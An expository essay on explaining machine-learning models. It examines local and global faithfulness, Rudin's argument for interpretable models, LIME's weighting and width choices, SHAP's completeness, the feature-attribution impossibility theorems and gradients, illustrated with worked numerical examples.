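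Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero, written max(0, x). A pair of these units can undo each other's effect:

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x

If x is 3, the result is 3 − 0, and if x is −3, it is 0 − 3. Suppose a network contains 1,000 such pairs and multiplies the result of each by its own weight wᵢ. Its output is then

Σ wᵢ · [max(0, x) − max(0, −x)] = (Σ wᵢ) · x

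If a network has 2,000 units and the weights add up to 0.7, "the output is 0.7 times x" is a short explanation that is correct for every input. A complicated calculation can therefore have a simple and completely faithful explanation.

Rudin points out that COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the owner published it.

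Of all the possible models that use 20 yes-or-no facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a loan, almost none have an exact one-page explanation. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applicants, and a model can approve or refuse each one. If we count models that make all the same decisions as one, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible models. A page of 3,000 characters, with 256 options for each character, can be filled in only 2 to the power of 24,000 ways. Each page can exactly describe the outputs of at most one model, so there are only enough different pages for a tiny fraction of the models.

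Jacovi and Goldberg argue briefly that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. That is too strong if faithfulness means matching outputs, because an explanation can leave out most of the model's steps and still match every output. The counting argument shows only that no method restricted to one page can be exact for every model. It doesn't show whether a particular model has an exact one-page explanation, because training doesn't produce models at random. A model that has learned a simple pattern may be one of the few with a short description. Ribeiro and colleagues were therefore right to say only that complete faithfulness is "often" impossible.

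The argument also assumes that the reader needs a description of the whole model. But one path through a decision tree is enough to explain one prediction. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 possible end points, too many to take in, but an applicant can read the ten answers that led to her refusal. Those answers give an exact rule for everyone who shares them and don't cover anyone else. One path is enough because the tree already divides its inputs into regions with a simple rule for each. A neural network usually has no such division for an explainer to use.

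### Rudin's objection

Rudin starts from much the same premise as Ribeiro and colleagues but draws a different conclusion. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. If an explanation agrees with a black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either. She argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, since such models provide their own explanations.

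An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time can be even worse than she suggests. If a lender's model refuses 90% of applicants, the explanation "the model refuses everyone" matches 90% of its decisions but is wrong about every approval. Checking that the surrogate and the model agree about one applicant helps only a little, because they can agree for different reasons, as the race example shows.

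Rudin's objection is strongest when someone, such as a judge or a defendant, has to act on a single explanation and cannot test it. It is weaker when engineers use explanations to look for faults, because they can confirm a suspected fault by other means. Rudin herself mentions a neural network that used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. She says even a black box with an explanation would have revealed this problem.

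Her main evidence for using interpretable models is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
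- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses over 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on these data.

CORELS looks for the list f that minimises

(share of training cases that f misclassifies) + λ · (number of rules in f)

CORELS's objective, like LIME's, adds a measure of error to a measure of complexity. But the error in CORELS is how far the model departs from the actual outcomes, rather than how far a surrogate departs from the model. If λ is 0.01, CORELS will add a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The rule list is itself the model, so a reader doesn't have to wonder whether it is faithful.

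The list replaces COMPAS but doesn't explain it. Two models that are each correct for 70% of people can disagree on up to 60% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. A defendant with a high COMPAS score therefore can't use the list to find out why the score is high.

A short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin calculates that if people enter 1% of the COMPAS factors incorrectly, more than half of the forms will contain an error. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain one, compared with 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and number of prior offences.

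Her other main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and processing it again. Their most accurate models were sparse, with few variables.

### Limits of interpretable models

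Even interpretable models can be hard to read if they are large enough, and Lipton suggests in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that they may then be less transparent than a compact neural network. An exact weight can also mislead readers about the world. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

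Two accurate models can show different patterns. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) discusses such models of demand for shared bicycles, which predict about equally well. Each pattern can describe its own model exactly without necessarily being true of cyclists.

These points don't refute Rudin, who wants explanations to be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg challenge her more directly by arguing that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in neural networks that gives each word in a text a weight. Some researchers took these weights to show which words mattered, but later work cast doubt on that. The warning applies to large networks with one readable component, but much less to CORELS, because its list of rules is the entire calculation.

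### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

How much accuracy Rudin's proposal would sacrifice depends on how well interpretable models perform. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and says simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features.

Some of the best interpretable models for tables are generalised additive models. Versions with interactions combine the curve for each feature with terms for pairs of features:

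y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ depends on two features together. The pneumonia model had this form, with 56 components. Doctors could see the asthma term directly and remove its effect by setting it to zero.

Weld and Bansal reported in 2018 that these models could compete with random forests and neural networks on data with a moderate number of meaningful features. For text, audio, images and video, which can have millions of features, they said existing interpretable models did not perform nearly as well. Rudin was more optimistic about images, arguing that developers could build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. The later concept-based image models partly support her view.

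For tabular data, the evidence for a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is mixed. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at classification. They didn't compare these methods with black boxes, but they cite Kruschel and colleagues' study of mainly additive models as strong evidence against the trade-off. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models lose accuracy when predictions depend mostly on interactions among many features.

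*XNNTab* (2025) compares interpretable and black-box models on seven datasets using macro F1, a classification score on which 1 is perfect. On five datasets, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of XGBoost, a black box made of many trees. On the other two, it trailed by 0.10 and 0.19. The choice of interpretable model mattered a great deal. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.974, the decision tree 0.932 and logistic regression 0.358.

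Simple models look worse in a larger comparison. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces leaderboard results for 41 methods on 142 datasets. In the table below, a method's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other methods that it won. Its error gap is how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines this measure and calls it "improvability".

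| Method | Win rate, predicting numbers | Win rate, classification | Error gap, predicting numbers | Error gap, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the leading black box | 0.870 | 0.813 | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 0.554 | 0.524 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| Linear models (tuned and combined) | 0.167 | 0.289 | 24.5% | 31.0% |

An error gap of 31% means that when a linear model has an error of 0.10, the best method typically has an error of about 0.07. Whether that matters depends on the decision, but the difference is much bigger than the one Rudin found in New York.

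The leaderboard tests only part of her case. Plain linear models are the simplest interpretable option, and additive models can fit curves that linear models can't. Her New York example also depended on people using what they learned from a model to improve the data, which a leaderboard with fixed datasets leaves out. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, acknowledge that their leaderboard tests models without this kind of feature work and that including it could change the ranking. They also found that the three best models ranked so high because each combined many tuned versions of itself, which makes the combined models even harder to follow.

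I think Rudin is right that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability isn't inevitable, but the recent results don't justify assuming that it will be small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, adding complexity gradually and measuring the difference in performance. Rudin proposes two regulations. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The weaker one is easier to defend because it would provide evidence of how large the trade-off is in each application.

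Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take much more computation and expertise to build, and that companies earn money from keeping models secret. A customer who wants to understand a decision that a company has already made also can't replace the company's model with an interpretable one.

### Choosing where to give up faithfulness

If a complex model has no short, exact description, any explanation that people can read will be wrong about some inputs or fail to cover them. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. It might also be faithful enough only in some regions of the input space, or even only for a single input.

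Which cases a surrogate misrepresents can matter more than how many. Suppose a surrogate misrepresents a lender's model for 10% of applicants. If those applicants are scattered unpredictably, Rudin's objection applies in full, because no applicant knows whether she is one of them. But if they are all self-employed, the lender can rely on the surrogate for salaried applicants and withhold the explanation from the rest.

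Ribeiro and colleagues give up faithfulness on inputs that differ greatly from the one being explained. A salaried applicant who wants to know why the model refused her needs an explanation that is accurate for applicants like her, even if it is wrong about how the model treats farmers with seasonal incomes.

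## What it means to be faithful near one instance

A loan applicant who asks why a model rejected her already knows the prediction and wants to know how it would change if some facts in her application were different. An explanation that is wrong about the model's predictions for nearly identical applications doesn't answer her question.

A locally faithful explanation has to match the model on inputs near the instance, as well as on the instance itself. If it only had to match on the instance, it could simply repeat the prediction. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that such an "explanation" is perfectly faithful but tells the reader nothing new.

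### LIME's measure of local faithfulness

LIME's loss is the weighted squared error of the surrogate g over the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Squaring the error on each copy stops overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out, and makes an error of 0.2 count four times as much as an error of 0.1. A copy's weight is 1 at distance D = 0 from the original and falls to 0.37 at σ, 0.02 at 2σ and 0.0001 at 3σ.

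The total grows with the number of copies, so totals are comparable only between surrogates tested on the same copies. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) divides the total by that number to get an average.

Suppose a model has one feature, with f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, and the reader asks about the prediction at x = 0.8. The straight line that best fits the whole curve by least squares is flat, at a height of 1/3, because the falling left half cancels out the rising right half. Anyone who took this line as an explanation would conclude that x has no effect. But at 0.8 the curve has a slope of 1.6, and its tangent there is 1.6x − 0.64. The table compares the two lines on five copies, with σ = 0.2.

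| Copy z | Weight | Model's prediction | Squared error of flat line | Squared error of tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.094 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.227 | 0.0001 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| −0.8 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.094 | 6.554 |
| Total without weights | | | 0.470 | 6.579 |
| Total with weights | | | 0.291 | 0.0006 |

Without the weights, the flat line would fit much better than the tangent, which has a very large error at −0.8. The weights make that error negligible because −0.8 is far from the instance.

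A feature can also matter over the whole range of inputs but not near a particular instance. Suppose f(x) is 5x, clipped so that it never goes above 1 or below −1. The function climbs steeply between −0.2 and 0.2 and is flat everywhere else. The best line over the whole range has a slope of about 1.48, so x looks very important. But small changes to x around 0.9 have no effect, because the prediction is 1 for every x from 0.2 upwards.

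Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that features can be important globally without being important locally, and vice versa. In the x² example, the flat line misses an effect that exists almost everywhere, because no straight line can express it. Other features matter only in some regions. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a decision tree, where features tested near the root influence predictions more widely than those tested only near the end of a path.

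### Whether global faithfulness guarantees local faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues claim that global faithfulness would imply local faithfulness. This is true if "global" means that the surrogate agrees with the model on every input, since that includes the inputs near the instance. It is also true if "global" means that the surrogate's error stays within some limit, such as 0.01, on every input, since the same limit then holds near the instance.

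However, even this limit guarantees only that the predictions are close, while an attribution often describes a slope. Günther and colleagues consider functions that stay close to a straight line but have tiny, steep wiggles, so their slopes can be completely different from the line's. If two functions differ by at most 0.01, their average slopes over an interval can differ by up to 0.02 divided by the interval's length. That is 0.1 for an interval of length 0.2 and 20 for one of length 0.001.

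High average agreement with a model, such as the percentage of test examples on which TREPAN's trees agreed with a neural network, does not guarantee faithfulness near one instance. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 99% of inputs and the instance's neighbourhood contains 10% of all inputs, the surrogate can be wrong on at most a tenth of the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood contains only 1% of inputs, the surrogate can be wrong on all of it.

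Laugel and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in LIME itself. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then used LIME to explain its predictions at three of them. The surrogates' boundaries between the two classes had similar slopes at all three points, although the forest's own boundary ran in different directions nearby. The researchers then measured how well each surrogate matched the forest inside circles of increasing size around its point. The match was significantly worse in small circles than in large ones.

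These surrogates were supposed to be local, yet they described the forest better overall than near the instance. Laugel and colleagues attribute this to LIME's sampling, which draws copies from the whole range of the data and relies only on weights to favour those closer to the instance. Anyone who checked the surrogates only over a wide area would have missed the problem.

A good match in one neighbourhood doesn't carry over to others either. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove that if no surrogate of the chosen type can reproduce the model exactly, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood will fit badly in another. They call this a "no free lunch" theorem. In the x² example, every straight line is off by at least 0.5 somewhere between −1 and 1, and the tangent at 0.8 is off by 2.56 at −0.8. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile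 to look for the best explanation without first specifying the neighbourhood.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness from the altered copies of the instance and showing the estimate to the user.

### Attributions that add up to the prediction

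SHAP has a property with a confusingly similar name. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call it "local accuracy":

f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the attribution of variable i, and φ₀ is the value the explanation starts from, usually the model's average prediction. The attributions must add up to the difference between this prediction and φ₀. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) also calls this property "additivity", which is less likely to mislead.

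Local accuracy is a condition on a single input, whereas local faithfulness concerns the inputs around it. Local accuracy alone is also very easy to satisfy. An explanation could attribute the whole difference to the applicant's shoe size, which is not an input to the model, and the sum would still be correct. SHAP's other requirements rule this out.

To calculate an attribution, SHAP starts from the average prediction and reveals the features of the instance one at a time. It records how much each feature changes the average, repeats this for every possible order, and takes the mean change for each feature.

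*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how this differs from describing the model near the instance. The model returns 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. Suppose x₁ is positive, x₂ is 2 and the hidden values come from a standard normal distribution. Revealing x₁ first raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 2, while revealing it after x₂ raises the average from 2 to 8. The attribution of x₁ is the mean of the two increases, 1.5 and 6, which is 3.75.

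It is 3.75 whether x₁ is 0.01 or 3. But at 0.01, a tiny decrease in x₁ lowers the prediction from 8 to −4, while at 3 no small change in x₁ has any effect.

In the researchers' test, the tabular version of LIME also gave x₁ an attribution of constant size. Garreau and von Luxburg note that its default software measures distance using the ones and zeros of the interpretable representation. A copy therefore counts as close if few of its variables have changed bins, even if their values have changed a lot.

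SHAP can also be calculated by fitting a linear surrogate to weighted copies, as LIME does, but its weights don't favour copies close to the instance. With M variables, of which k keep their original values, Lundberg and Lee's formula for the weight is

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of M. With four variables, a copy that keeps three of them has a weight of 0.25, but so does a copy that keeps only one.

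The attributions also depend on whom the instance is compared with. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the attribution of feature j is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). *Do not explain without context* (2021) applies Shapley values, the game-theory method behind SHAP, to a credit score of 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings. For a customer with wages of 40, wages had the most positive effect when the customer was compared with the whole population, but the most negative when the customer was compared with people who had repaid their loans.

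If the average wage were 30 in the whole population and 50 among those who repaid (both figures are invented), the attribution would be +16.7 relative to the first average and −16.7 relative to the second. Both are correct, because they compare the customer's wage with different averages. In either case, one more unit of wages adds 5/3 to the score, which is what she needs to know if she wants to raise her score.

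### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attributions can be useless for learning how a model behaves near an instance. Their main results apply to any method with two properties:

- It is complete: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over a baseline, which can be a population or a single reference input.
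- It is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the instance.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose it predicts the probability of repayment from income, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and the baseline is a population whose incomes are spread evenly over that range. By completeness, the attribution to income must be f(x) minus the average prediction.

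An applicant has an income of 0 and a predicted probability of 0.5. Within 0.2 of her income, the model's prediction might rise with a slope of 1, fall with a slope of −1 or stay flat. In all three cases the average prediction in this interval is 0.5. The interval contains a fifth of the population, so if the average prediction outside it is m, the attribution is

0.5 − (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × m) = 0.4 − 0.8m

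| Prediction near the applicant, as income increases | Average prediction elsewhere (m) | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Falls | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Stays flat | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Rises | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rises | 0.75 | −0.20 |

The attribution depends entirely on the model's predictions for people unlike her. She can't tell from an attribution of +0.20 whether a higher income would help, harm or make no difference. An attribution of zero doesn't mean that income has no effect, either. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measure of patient survival.

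The theorems extend this to any instance, any feature and any two ways the model might behave near the instance. Their two main assumptions are that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour with various piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

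Suppose a user must decide from an attribution alone which of the two behaviours the model has. Specificity is the probability of being right when the model has the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of being right when it has the second, in each case for the least favourable model. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, or 1 in total. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no complete and linear attribution method can give a total above 1.

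The theorem is about the worst-case model, so it doesn't settle whether SHAP works for the models people actually train. For a linear model, for example, the attributions describe the local behaviour exactly. But the problem can be common even in simple models. The researchers considered models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 disagreed with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

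The experiments used neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if the output would increase when a feature went up rather than down, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Features changed by up to 10% of their range in each direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, although this version of LIME used small random changes around the instance instead of bins.

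On images, all the methods performed close to chance. But each feature was a single pixel, so this result is weak evidence about explanations that use superpixels.

Despite the theorems, one can still investigate local behaviour directly by changing the input and querying the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect at least 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together.

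*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises Bilodeau and colleagues' result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That is misleading, because SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity. The theorem shows that these properties don't make attributions reliable for questions about nearby inputs. SHAP can still answer why a prediction is higher or lower than average, provided the reader knows which average. Sarpong and Commey's main recommendation would help with this, since they ask researchers to report choices such as the reference input along with the attributions.

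### Gradients and flat models

If the neighbourhood shrinks towards a single point, a linear explanation turns into the gradient, which consists of the model's slope for each feature:

∂f/∂xⱼ = the limit of [f(x with xⱼ increased by h) − f(x)] / h as h approaches 0

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the instance many times and averages the model's gradients at the noisy copies. Han and colleagues show that this is equivalent to fitting a linear surrogate whose slopes match the model's as closely as possible across those copies. As the noise shrinks, the result approaches the ordinary gradient.

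LIME's weights are also related to the model's gradient. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for a linear model, the average weights from tabular LIME are proportional to the model's slopes. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reports that summing the slopes over a superpixel's pixels can approximate its LIME weight. But for complicated functions, the slopes at the original image may not give a good linear approximation, because the model can behave differently between that image and the covered version.

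Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood of the input, the gradient can always distinguish a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does, whereas SHAP may fail to.

When a model is confident about an instance, its predicted probability often barely changes nearby. Many classifiers calculate a score s and convert it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The slope of p is the slope of s multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Every feature of a very confident prediction therefore seems to have almost no influence. The ranking of the features doesn't change, because the factor is the same for all of them. An engineer can avoid the problem by explaining s instead of p.

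Other models are flat in places, so even the ranking disappears. In the clipped model, the gradient at 0.9 is zero. Günther and colleagues note that a decision tree has a gradient of zero at almost every input, because its predictions change only when an input crosses one of its thresholds.

A gradient of zero is locally faithful to the clipped model, since small changes in x don't change the prediction. But this neighbourhood is too small for a reader who wants to know why the model predicted 1 and not −1. They could wrongly conclude from the zero that x didn't matter, when x is the only feature the model uses. SHAP suits this question better. If the baseline is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average prediction is 0, so x gets an attribution of +1, the whole difference between the prediction and the average.

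Laugel and colleagues propose finding the nearest input that the model classifies differently and fitting the surrogate around that input instead. If the clipped model's class changes at 0, this surrogate would show the steep slope there. It would explain what would change the decision, but not how the model behaves around 0.9.

A gradient may not even describe a small neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if knowing it reduces the complexity of the set of possible models. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can fit random labels. If the reader knows that the model is linear, the prediction and gradient at one instance identify it completely. But if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere, the prediction and gradient are not informative. Bending almost any such model in a tiny region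 around the instance can change its slope there without changing its predictions elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP explanations of decision trees, unless the trees are shallow.

Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations of complex models provide no tangible information on their own. That holds for a reader who knows nothing else about the model, but a developer can usually find out more. The researchers suggest disclosing how robust or simple the model is, or confirming that the explanation holds throughout a region around the instance.

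For a model with one feature, a limit on curvature is enough to give such a region. If the slope changes by at most M for each unit of x, the tangent is wrong by at most Mh²/2 at a distance h from the instance. For x², M is 2, so the error is at most h². A reader who can tolerate an error of 0.01 can therefore rely on the tangent at 0.8 for any x between 0.7 and 0.9.

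## How large the neighbourhood should be

The formula for x² gives its curvature, so anyone can calculate how far from a point to trust the tangent. Nobody has such a formula for a black box, so whoever produces the explanation has to choose which inputs count as near, and a different choice can reverse the explanation's conclusion.

Suppose the model is f(x) = sin(x), with x in radians, and the reader asks about the prediction at x = 0. The straight line that best fits the curve between −h and h, by least squares, passes through the origin. Its slope is

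∫ x · sin(x) dx / ∫ x² dx = 3(sin h − h cos h) / h³

where both integrals run from −h to h. The table also gives each line's R², where 1 would be a perfect fit.

| h | Slope of the best line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| π | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 2π | −0.08 | 0.15 |

With h = 0.5, a reader would conclude that raising x raises the prediction almost one for one, but with h = 2π, they would conclude that it lowers the prediction slightly. At about h = 4.49, the slope is zero and x seems not to matter. Each line is the best fit for its interval, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal a problem. The reader could at least tell from the low R² not to rely on the widest line.

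The shape of the neighbourhood matters as well as its size. If the copies cover a very wide range evenly and LIME weights them by closeness, the slope is e^(−σ²/4), which shrinks towards zero as the width σ grows but never becomes negative.

The right size for the neighbourhood depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant who could earn another €200 a month needs an explanation that holds over that range, but it doesn't have to hold at ten times her income. A lender planning to raise all its income thresholds by €1,000 needs an explanation that holds over a wider range.

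### Sampling far away and weighting afterwards

LIME's default sampling method for tabular data makes it hard to examine the model's behaviour close to any given instance. According to Laugel and colleagues, it draws its samples from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, wherever the instance lies.

Narrowing the width works badly when there are many features, because there may be no nearby copies to give more weight to. For an instance that is average in every respect, a copy might count as close if each of its features is within half a standard deviation of the instance's. With two independent features, about 730 of 5,000 copies are close. With 20, the chance that any one copy is close is about 5 in a billion, so LIME would almost certainly have none.

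The results fit this account. Laugel and colleagues compared LIME's default width of 0.75√d, where d is the number of features, with a narrower one on the two interlocking crescents, which have only two features. The narrower width raised the average local faithfulness score from 0.89 to 0.96. On four real datasets, choosing the best width for each helped much less.

They also tested their own method, which samples around the nearest input in a different class. It finds that input by generating points in larger and larger spheres around the instance, then samples evenly from a ball around that input. The ball lies across the model's boundary, so it should contain examples of both classes. A ball around the instance might contain only refused applicants, and a surrogate fitted only to them could not show what separates refusals from approvals.

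| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Sampling at the nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

To get these scores, the researchers drew new points evenly from a ball around each instance. Its radius was 5% of the distance from the instance to the farthest point in the dataset. They compared the surrogate with the model, a random forest of 200 trees, using AUC, the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random point from one of the model's classes than to a random point from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the credit data, LIME's surrogates ranked such a pair wrongly about a third of the time.

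Results varied widely between customers. On the credit data, the standard deviation was 0.21 for default LIME and 0.12 for the new method, so some explanations were much worse than the average.

The comparison also slightly favours the new method, because it fits its surrogates to the model's classes, which the score tests, whereas LIME fits predicted probabilities. A ball that lies entirely within one class has no boundary to test, and Laugel and colleagues say they still have to deal with cases where the radius is too small. Even so, moving the copies helped much more than tuning the width.

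### A width that makes a feature vanish

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out exactly what tabular LIME returns in a simple case, where the model is linear, the copies come from a normal distribution with independent features, and LIME uses its default quartile bins. They write the closeness weight as exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is the straight-line distance and ν is the width.

With enough copies, LIME's weight for feature j settles at a fixed value. Their formula for this value amounts to

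weight of feature j = aⱼ × (average of feature j inside the instance's bin − average outside it)

Here aⱼ is the model's own slope for the feature, and both averages count close copies more. If the model ignores a feature, aⱼ is zero and so is the weight. But the factor in brackets differs from feature to feature. The researchers tested LIME on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further features that the model ignores. LIME correctly gave those eight a weight of about zero, but it gave x₁ a weight of 11.4 and x₂ one of −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both.

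The factor also depends on the width. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the instance's value is 0.5, and the model's slope is 10. The instance's bin runs from 0 to 0.67. The table shows the formula's results at three widths.

| Width ν | Average inside the bin | Average outside the bin | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | +1.3 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
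| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −1.1 |

A wide neighbourhood includes many copies below the bin, near the mean of the data. A narrow one is centred closer to the instance and includes relatively more copies above the bin. At an intermediate width of 0.69, the two sides balance and the feature disappears from the explanation. In the researchers' own test, x₂ vanished when they reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, while x₁ kept its weight. Someone could choose a width that hides a feature, by accident or on purpose.

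Very small widths also fail, because only copies in the same bins as the instance still count. Every variable is 1 in all of those copies, so the surrogate can do no better than predict a constant. Even at a sensible width, the surrogate's prediction for the instance itself generally has some error that adding more copies doesn't remove.

These results concern a simplified LIME. The standard software uses a bin-based distance, and with independent features, neither of the two averages changes with the width. The weight can still be zero if the averages happen to be equal, but changing the width would not cause this. Garreau and von Luxburg chose a linear model to see whether LIME works in an easy case, and they expect its faults to get worse with complicated models. They offer no rule for choosing the width and call the question open.

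### What counts as close

Defining a neighbourhood's width requires a measure of distance. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) lists several, from straight-line distance to measures based on meaning, such as one that treats all images of the same class as close.

In a table, the distance between two rows depends on the units. If an engineer measures distance in raw numbers, an extra €10 of income puts a copy as far away as ten more years at the same address. Most engineers therefore divide each feature by its standard deviation. If that is €10,000 for income and 5 years for time at an address, a copy with €10,000 more is as close as one with 5 more years. This rule is consistent, but it doesn't take into account what the applicant could change. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest replacing the ball with an ellipsoid whose radius in each direction reflects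 the user's needs. It could be narrow for income and have no width for age.

For text, LIME's cosine distance depends only on the share of words that a copy keeps. The copy "I hate" keeps two of the four words in the film-review sentence and has a weight of 0.25. With the same width, a 400-word post with 200 words missing also has a weight of 0.25, though few people would consider it close to the original.

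Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that the default width of 0.75√d can't be truly local because it is above 1 whenever there are two or more features. Their conclusion seems right, but a width above 1 is weak evidence for it, since distances also grow with the number of features. Better evidence comes from the weights. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the instance is average, a typical random copy lies at a distance of about √d, where LIME's formula gives it a weight of about 0.17. So a copy that is no closer to the instance than a random member of the population still noticeably affects the explanation.

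Researchers often just pick a smaller width. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, uses a width of 0.1 and 200 copies per instance "to preserve locality". Whether 0.1 is large or small depends on how the features are scaled.

### Copies that could not exist

A copy can be close to the instance and still be impossible. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, so the model is not guaranteed to behave on the copies as it does on real data. If LIME alters age and time at an address separately, it may produce a 19-year-old who has lived in the same flat for 30 years. The training data contains no one like that, so the model's prediction may be arbitrary, but LIME still fits the surrogate to it along with the others.

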